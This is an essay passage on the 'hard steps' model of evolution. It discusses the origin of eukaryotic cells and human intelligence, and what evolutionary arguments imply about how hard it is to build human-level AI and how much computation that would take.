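Complex multicellular life, by contrast, evolved in at least six groups of eukaryotes, so it does not look hard. Those who still count the origin of animals as a hard step describe it more narrowly, as the origin of complex bodies with cells that can swallow other cells. The walled cells of plants and fungi cannot do this, and animals are the only surviving group that combines this ability with complex bodies.

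Almost any innovation becomes unique if the description is narrow enough. Prokaryotes have evolved nucleus-like structures, internal membranes and internal skeletons, and some even have other cells living inside them, but they rarely have more than one of these complex traits at a time. Only the combination is unique to eukaryotes. Booth and Doolittle (2015) argue in *Eukaryogenesis, how special really?* that any long chain of evolutionary events looks extremely improbable afterwards, whether it leads to a eukaryote or a red kangaroo, so the origin of eukaryotes "is not unique in its uniqueness". Their argument undermines the inference from a unique outcome to a hard step, though every route to a complex cell could still be improbable.

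### The energy argument

Booth and Doolittle also question whether eukaryotes have greater evolutionary potential than other cells, or only seem to because we are eukaryotes ourselves. The biochemist Nick Lane and the biologist William Martin replied in a letter, *Eukaryotes really are special, and mitochondria are why*. Their case relies on their earlier paper, *The energetics of genome complexity* (Lane and Martin 2010), which argued that prokaryotes cannot become complex because they lack the energy to use many more genes.

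A microbe spends about 2 per cent of its energy on copying DNA and about 75 per cent on making proteins. Extra genes therefore take little energy to copy but a lot to use, and a bacterium making ten times as many kinds of protein would need nearly ten times the energy. Respiring bacteria produce energy across the membrane at their surface. As a cell grows, its volume increases faster than its surface, so a large bacterium has less energy for each unit of volume. Mitochondria remove this limit by filling the inside of the cell with energy-producing membrane.

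In Lane and Martin's data, an average single-celled eukaryote has nearly 5,000 times the power of an average bacterium but only about four times as many genes, so it has about 1,200 times as much power per gene. Lane and Martin conclude that mitochondria allowed a 200,000-fold expansion in the number of genes a cell could express. This is a theoretical ceiling, since their average eukaryote has just 20,000 genes.

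The factor of 200,000 appears to rest on a mistake. Lane and Martin first divide the power of an ordinary bacterium among 20,000 genes, which leaves each gene with 4,600 times less than in the eukaryote. They then enlarge the bacterium to 50 times its radius and divide the power per gene by another 50 because the surface-to-volume ratio has fallen. But the enlarged cell has 2,500 times as much membrane. If power is proportional to membrane area, as they assume, its total power would be about half the eukaryote's, and so would its power per gene.

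Lane and Martin's argument about how cells control respiration does not depend on that calculation. They think some genes must be near the energy-producing membrane so that the cell can respond quickly to changes in voltage. *Epulopiscium*, a bacterium up to 0.6 millimetres long, fits this idea because it keeps up to 600,000 copies of its whole genome along its outer membrane. Mitochondria do the same job with tiny genomes that have lost nearly all their genes. Lane and Martin estimate that 200,000 copies of the bacterial genome contain more than 100 times as much DNA as 200,000 mitochondrial genomes. They think only a merger could have produced this division of labour. Either a bacterium with a eukaryote-sized genome powered from its outer membrane or a eukaryote whose ancestors never had mitochondria would refute their argument.

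In *Response to Martin and colleagues*, Lynch and Marinov (2018) reject the claim of an energy jump. In their analyses, energy capacity rises smoothly with cell size, and eukaryotes continue the trend seen in prokaryotes. They found no break in the data on ribosomes, which make proteins, or in the energy needed for membranes and the number of energy-producing enzymes. They also consider power per gene a meaningless measure, because a large cell will score well on it simply by being large.

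The data favour Lynch and Marinov on the size of the effect. *Revisiting the hypothesis of an energetic barrier to genome complexity* points out that Lane and Martin had figures for only 12 eukaryotes and 55 prokaryotes. *Breath-giving cooperation* adds that some eukaryotes have lost their mitochondria and still live as complex cells, with about 10,000 genes, barely more than large prokaryotes have. These cells inherited their complexity from ancestors with mitochondria, so they show that a cell can maintain complexity without mitochondria, but not that it could have evolved complexity without them.

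Confirming or refuting Lane and Martin's energy argument would not settle whether the origin of the eukaryotic cell was a hard step. If they are right, complex cells need mitochondria, but we cannot infer from that how often prokaryotes merge successfully. If they are wrong, the merger may still have been improbable for some other reason.

### One merger or a long assembly?

Recent genetic work has moved the debate from energy to the order of events. Bernabeu, Manzano-Morales and colleagues (2026), in *Gene ancestries reveal diverse microbial associations during eukaryogenesis*, reconstructed the gene families of the last common ancestor of all eukaryotes. They compared these families with tens of thousands of genomes from bacteria, archaea and viruses, and built evolutionary trees to find each family's closest relatives. They estimated the order in which the genes arrived by measuring the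 length of the branch between the split from the donor group and the eukaryotic ancestor. A longer branch suggests an earlier transfer, after allowing for differences in how fast genes evolve.

Besides the archaeal host and the ancestor of mitochondria, the analysis points to two main bacterial sources of genes, the Planctomycetota and the Myxococcota. IRB Barcelona, where the team works, describes the Planctomycetota genes as an older signal than the mitochondrial one. The Myxococcota genes arrived closer to the time of the mitochondria, and some of them help to make lipids and membranes. Other genes seem to come from giant viruses, which may have carried them between microbes. The results imply that the ancestors of eukaryotes were taking in foreign genes before they acquired mitochondria.

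The referees had serious doubts about the first version of the paper, which attributed about 10 per cent of the ancestor's genes to viruses. According to the *Peer Review File*, one referee noted that an earlier study had found few transfers from viruses to eukaryotes. Another thought the statistical threshold for identifying donors was too lenient, and suspected that the method for finding "waves" of transfer was circular because it discarded the longest branches and so tended to produce a neat peak. This referee added that repeated exchanges of DNA between neighbours could explain the pattern without symbiosis.

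Extinct or undiscovered relatives of the donors could also distort the branch lengths. Bernabeu, Manzano Morales and Gabaldón Esteban (2025) tested for this distortion in *Phylogeny-aware Simulations Suggest a Low Impact of Unsampled Lineages* and concluded that it was small.

Outside experts welcomed the published paper but disagreed about how much it establishes. Ratcliff, one of the biologists behind the light-harvesting model, considers it a compelling case that the eukaryotic cell was assembled gradually from many microbes. Ruiz-Trillo, of Spain's Institute of Evolutionary Biology, also favours a gradual origin but doubts that anyone can identify the microbes involved. Bacteria swap genes so often that a gene now typical of Myxococcota could have arrived with the ancestor of mitochondria.

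Other studies estimate the donors' shares very differently. *Reconstructing the last common ancestor of all eukaryotes* (2024) cites an analysis in which only 7 per cent of the gene families acquired from prokaryotes came from the Asgard archaea, the host's group. *Dominant contribution of Asgard archaea to eukaryogenesis* attributes half of the evidence to them in its most reliable set of gene families. There is less disagreement about when mitochondria arrived. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain says that Bernabeu and colleagues largely agree with two other recent *Nature* papers that mitochondria arrived late. One of those papers is *Dated gene duplications elucidate the evolutionary assembly of eukaryotes*, by Kay, Spang and colleagues. A late arrival is hard to reconcile with Lane and Martin's view that the nucleus and the other complex features came after mitochondria.

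The new evidence that the eukaryotic cell arose gradually does not show that it arose more than once. One lineage could have collected genes from a dozen partners over hundreds of millions of years while no other lineage did so, and the number of known origins is still one. The evidence does change what the hard-steps model has to explain, because the cell may have arisen through many modest steps rather than a single improbable merger.

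The effect on the model depends on how slow those steps were. Suppose there were ten in sequence, each taking 100 million years on average. Together they would take about 1 billion years, give or take 0.3 billion, and nearly every suitable planet would complete them within 3 billion years. The origin of the eukaryotic cell would then resemble one of Watson's delays. If each step instead took 1 billion years on average, only about one planet in 900 would complete all ten in 3 billion years, although none of the steps would be hard by itself. So the origin of the cell could still have been unlikely even if it consisted of many smaller steps.

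The time Earth has left somewhat limits how many of the steps could have been hard. If there were ten hard steps and 1.35 to 1.86 billion years remain, only 3 to 8 per cent of planets that complete all ten in time would do so as early as humans appeared on Earth.

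## Human intelligence and the argument about how hard AI is

Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of hard steps and found *Homo sapiens* on all eight and the eukaryotic cell on six. Whether human intelligence was a hard step matters outside biology because philosophers and technologists have used its evolution to estimate how difficult it is to create artificial intelligence (AI).

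### Is human intelligence unique?

Mills and colleagues find most components of human intelligence in other animals. Crows use tools, and wolves and dogs can follow another animal's gaze. Octopuses use tools too, although their last common ancestor with mammals was probably a tiny marine worm. On this view, humans differ from other species mostly in degree. Mills and colleagues add that human-like intelligence may have evolved several times among our extinct relatives, or among primates generally, and that humans then drove their rivals to extinction. Researchers still dispute whether humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction.

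Incumbency of this kind could explain why humans have no rivals today, but not why no technological species came before them. Watson counts human intelligence as an unlikely step because he sees "no fundamental reason" why such a species could not have arisen at any time in the last 500 million years. The air probably held too little oxygen for people during the first 80 to 100 million years of that period, but that still leaves about 400 million years.

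A step that took 400 million years on Earth is not necessarily hard. If 400 million years were also the average wait, the step would take at least that long on 37 per cent of planets and would happen within 1.5 billion years on 98 per cent. Watson's remark also assumes that the animals of 400 million years ago were about as likely to give rise to a technological species as those of today.

Fossils suggest that the ancestors of today's large-brained mammals had relatively small brains. In *Children of time*, Mussini (2023) compared animals' brain sizes with those expected for their body sizes. The last common ancestor of whales and hippos had a brain less than half the expected size, while dolphins have brains four to five times the expected size. Early relatives of elephants, about 35 million years ago, had brains roughly a tenth as large by this measure as those of living elephants. Mussini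 counts at least eight lineages that independently became intelligent, social tool users within about the last 100 million years: apes, Old World monkeys, New World monkeys, whales and dolphins, elephants, crows, parrots, and the group containing octopuses and squid.

Older fossils offer no comparable candidates. Even troodontids, the dinosaurs with the largest brains for their size, only matched ostriches and chickens. This counts against another suggestion by Mills and colleagues, that an earlier industrial civilization could have disappeared without leaving recognizable traces.

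Mussini proposes that intelligence rose recently because the number of animal lineages grew roughly exponentially, so large brains had more and more chances to evolve. A technological species would then have been much less likely 400 million years ago than today, even with enough oxygen. He does not think an environmental window explains the rise, because intelligence increased in different climates and habitats.

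Mussini also argues that the last step was quick. Humans appeared within about 100 million years of the first intelligent, social tool users, although such animals could survive on Earth for about 1.3 billion years in total. If the last step were hard, then among planets where it happened within that period, only about 8 per cent would reach it this early. This is moderate evidence that the step was not hard, though it depends on the starting point, which he chose already knowing the outcome.

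Open-ended cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps and improves what earlier ones invented, still sets humans apart. Dornhaus, in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, accepts that learning, tool use and problem solving evolve often, but thinks human-like intelligence may be a rare accident. Brains use a lot of resources, and natural selection favours a mental skill only when its benefit to reproduction outweighs that burden. A bee that feeds on one species of cactus does well with fixed behaviour, while a bumblebee that visits many kinds of flower benefits from learning. Having one such skill is also a poor predictor of whether a species has others.

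Dornhaus doubts that practical benefits of this kind can explain the human brain. She favours sexual selection, in which a trait becomes exaggerated because it attracts mates, as the peacock's tail did. This is a hypothesis, and even if it is correct, the rarity of human intelligence would depend on how often mate choice favours cleverness, which nobody knows.

### From evolution to engineering

The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in 1976 that animal intelligence should give engineers confidence, just as birds, bats and insects showed that flight was possible before people built aircraft. The philosopher David Chalmers made a similar argument in 2010. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, set out the reasoning in four premises:

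1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human intelligence, doing so was not hard for evolution.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, creating human-level AI is not extremely difficult for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely difficult, engineers will probably do it before long.

Shulman and Bostrom accept the first premise and grant the fourth, so the argument depends on the other two. "Hard" means something slightly different in the second premise than in "hard step". They contrast a universe in which human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life and one in which it evolves on one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A single hard step with an expected waiting time ten times the habitable lifetime would still happen on about one planet in ten, which would weaken the argument only slightly.

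The selection effect undermines the second premise. Shulman illustrates this with sonar in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* The sonar of bats and dolphins is good evidence that sonar is not absurdly hard to evolve, because observers could easily have found themselves on a planet without it. But observers could not have found themselves on a planet without intelligence, so the existence of human intelligence does not show whether intelligence evolves on most planets or almost none.

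### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

That conclusion depends on how people should reason from their own existence, a question philosophers dispute. Under the self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in some group, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the self-indication assumption, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues declined to adopt, they should also favor hypotheses under which more observers exist.

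Shulman and Bostrom use a thought experiment to compare the rules. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. Before they see their room numbers, people who use self-sampling alone consider heads and tails equally likely. If they then learn that they are in one of the first ten rooms, they become 99 per cent confident of heads, because those rooms would hold everyone after heads but only 1 per cent of people after tails. People who also accept self-indication start out 99 per cent confident of tails, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning that they are in one of the first ten rooms brings them back to even odds.

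Because of the selection effect, self-sampling does not support either view of how easily intelligence evolves. Self-indication strongly favours easy evolution, because easy evolution would produce far more observers. Under self-indication, someone who began with equal confidence in Shulman and Bostrom's two scenarios would end up considering the easy one 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the hard one.

Self-indication makes evolution look easier only up to a point. If intelligence usually evolved very quickly, most civilizations would arise on young planets, and fewer observers would live on a planet as old as ours. The rule therefore seems to favour an intermediate difficulty, at which intelligence typically takes several billion years but arises fairly reliably.

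The second premise would hold under the self-indication assumption, but almost regardless of the biological evidence. Even evidence favouring the hard scenario by a trillion trillion to one would not overturn that conclusion. Shulman and Bostrom therefore also examine what can be inferred from the evolutionary record under the self-sampling assumption alone.

### Evidence that survives the selection effect

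Convergent evolution is informative about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve, because observers must find that it evolved in their own ancestry but need not find it anywhere else. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and had a very primitive nervous system. Our lineage separated from that of crows about 300 million years ago and from that of elephants about 100 million years ago. All three lineages produced animals with complex learning, good memory and tool use. A crow named Betty, without training, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Evolving this level of intelligence from a simple nervous system was evidently not extremely improbable on Earth.

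The evidence does not cover the steps before these animals' common ancestor or the steps from their level of intelligence to the human level. They all inherited neurons from that ancestor, and neurons may have been very hard to evolve. The ancestor may also have had some less visible feature that made large brains possible later. Eyes, for example, evolved separately in many lineages but all rely on light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. No other lineage has reached human-level intelligence, and the brains of crows and octopuses may work in ways that would not scale up to it. Shulman and Bostrom compare these brains with chess programs, which beat people at chess but could not easily be adapted to anything else.

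The timing of human evolution provides a second kind of evidence. Shulman and Bostrom cite a calculation by Hanson that assumes Earth will stay habitable for another 1.1 billion years. If intelligence required seven hard steps, only 21 per cent of the planets that produced intelligent life would have done so as early as Earth did. If Earth instead has 1.86 billion habitable years left, as Graham, Halevy and Abbot estimate, the figure falls to about 9 per cent.

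Neither percentage rules out seven steps, but the same calculation does rule out hundreds. This matters for AI because the dates are strong evidence against the idea that luck sped up the whole evolution of the brain through a long series of improbable improvements. The dates do not limit how improbable any one step was, so a single step with odds of one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ would fit them.

Hard steps are also unlikely to fall close together. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that at most one has occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. If there were five hard steps and the last was the origin of humans, the chance that another also fell within those 6 million years is about 0.5 per cent. In his slides Shulman extends the limit to the whole history of primates, where it is less certain because the chance of a second hard step over 70 million years is about 6 per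 cent.

If chimpanzees are at most one hard step from humans, an engineer who could build a chimpanzee-level mind might have at most one very difficult problem left, though that problem could be enormous. Shulman notes that if no such problem remains, human-level AI might follow chimpanzee-level AI with little warning.

### What the biologists' objections change

Neither Mills and colleagues nor Watson discuss AI, so what their objections imply for the argument is a matter of inference.

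If environmental windows explain why humans evolved late, Carter's reason for thinking that intelligence is hard to evolve no longer holds, but this doesn't show that it evolves easily. People who use self-sampling would return to whatever they believed before they considered the date, adjusted for the evidence from other animals. Windows would make more difference to people who accept self-indication. For them, the late date was one of the few reasons not to conclude that intelligence evolves very easily, and with windows, observers would find themselves on old planets even if it did.

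Shulman and Bostrom recognized that delays reduce the number of hard steps the timing allows. Assuming seven hard steps and Watson's estimate of the time remaining, his delay of 1.5 billion years lowers the share of successful planets that would be as early as Earth from 21 to 11 per cent. With the same delay and 1.86 billion years remaining, the share is about 4 per cent. This strengthens the case against a long series of lucky steps, but a planet with two hard steps does not necessarily have better odds than one with seven, because each of the two could be far less probable.

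Incumbency weakens the inference that human intelligence must have been hard to evolve because it arose only once. Shulman and Bostrom also argue that a species that spreads across the planet and occupies the niche for advanced tool users will usually be alone in that niche, however easily its intelligence evolved. However, incumbency could also make intelligence rarer. Suppose that nervous systems evolve easily but only a few designs can grow into human-like brains. If the first design to appear fills the available niches, most planets would be stuck with one that can't. The rare successful planets would show no unusual delay, so we could not tell from the timing of evolution that they had been lucky.

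The disputes over photosynthesis and the eukaryotic cell matter much less for AI, because engineers have electricity and computers and do not need to reinvent photosynthesis or mitochondria. If Snyder-Beattie and colleagues are right that intelligent life is extremely rare, but only because complex cells are hard to evolve, AI could still be easy. Proof that complex cells evolve readily would not mean that AI is easier to build, either. The relevant part of the record runs from the first nervous systems to humans, and the geological objections have the least bearing on that period.

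None of the objections supports the third premise, which moves from evolution to engineering. Shulman's slides give a reason to accept it, which is that people can plan and use theory, while natural selection can only test small random changes. Engineers have built supersonic aircraft and nuclear reactors, neither of which evolved in animals. But natural selection had vastly more time and more trials, and its advantage may be larger for some problems than for others. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that confidence in engineers needs support from outside the evolutionary argument, and that enough such confidence would make the evolutionary argument unnecessary.

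### Evolution as a bound on computation

A more specific version of the argument replaces the third premise with the claim that if natural selection produced human intelligence, engineers with enough computing power could in principle produce it by simulating natural selection. Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power this would take.

Shulman and Bostrom assumed that most of the computation would go into simulating the brains of the competing animals. About 10¹⁹ insects are alive at any time. Giving each of them the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, and multiplying by ten to cover all other animals, yields 10²⁵ neurons. Simulating one neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second in a very simple model and billions in a highly detailed one. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would also need to run a billion times faster than life. They put the total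 at 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. The upper figure follows from their inputs, but the lower one seems about a thousand times too small, since even their least demanding models of the brain give at least 10³⁴.

The fastest supercomputer of the time performed 10¹⁶ floating-point operations per second, and Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a century of progress at the usual rate would not close the gap. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, which natural selection did not do, and by testing simulated animals without running their whole lives. Shulman and Bostrom could not say whether the reduction would be a factor of 10⁵ or 10²⁵.

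Forecasters have since used evolution as an upper bound on the computation needed for AI, for example in Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" method. Because of the selection effect, the computation in one run of Earth's history is not an upper bound. If only one planet in a million with animals produces human-level intelligence, engineers should expect to need about a million simulated histories. If the odds are one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, simulating evolution to produce AI is hopeless. The correction should count only luck in the part of evolution that engineers would simulate, so an improbable origin of life would not increase the computation needed.

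### What AI progress has shown since

Engineers took a route that required far less computation. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Jared Kaplan of the AI company Anthropic reports that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Even Shulman and Bostrom's lower figure amounts to about 3 × 10³⁸ operations over a year, about three trillion times as many.

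AI results are also far better evidence about how hard AI is than anything in the fossil record. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong writer djbinder counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than mathematicians solved from 1992 to 2025. Forecasters still disagree about how soon AI will match people at everything. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, citing its rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil gives a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Whether evolution needed luck to produce humans now has little bearing on such forecasts.

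The success of AI does not settle how hard it was for intelligence to evolve. Engineers borrowed the idea of a neural network from brains and trained their systems on an enormous body of human writing, whereas natural selection had no working brain to copy and no record of intelligent thought to learn from. AI progress is some evidence that workable designs for intelligence are not vanishingly rare, but it is only weak evidence of how often natural selection would find one. A better test would be to try repeatedly to evolve intelligence in a simulated world, without human data or brain-inspired designs, and count the successes.
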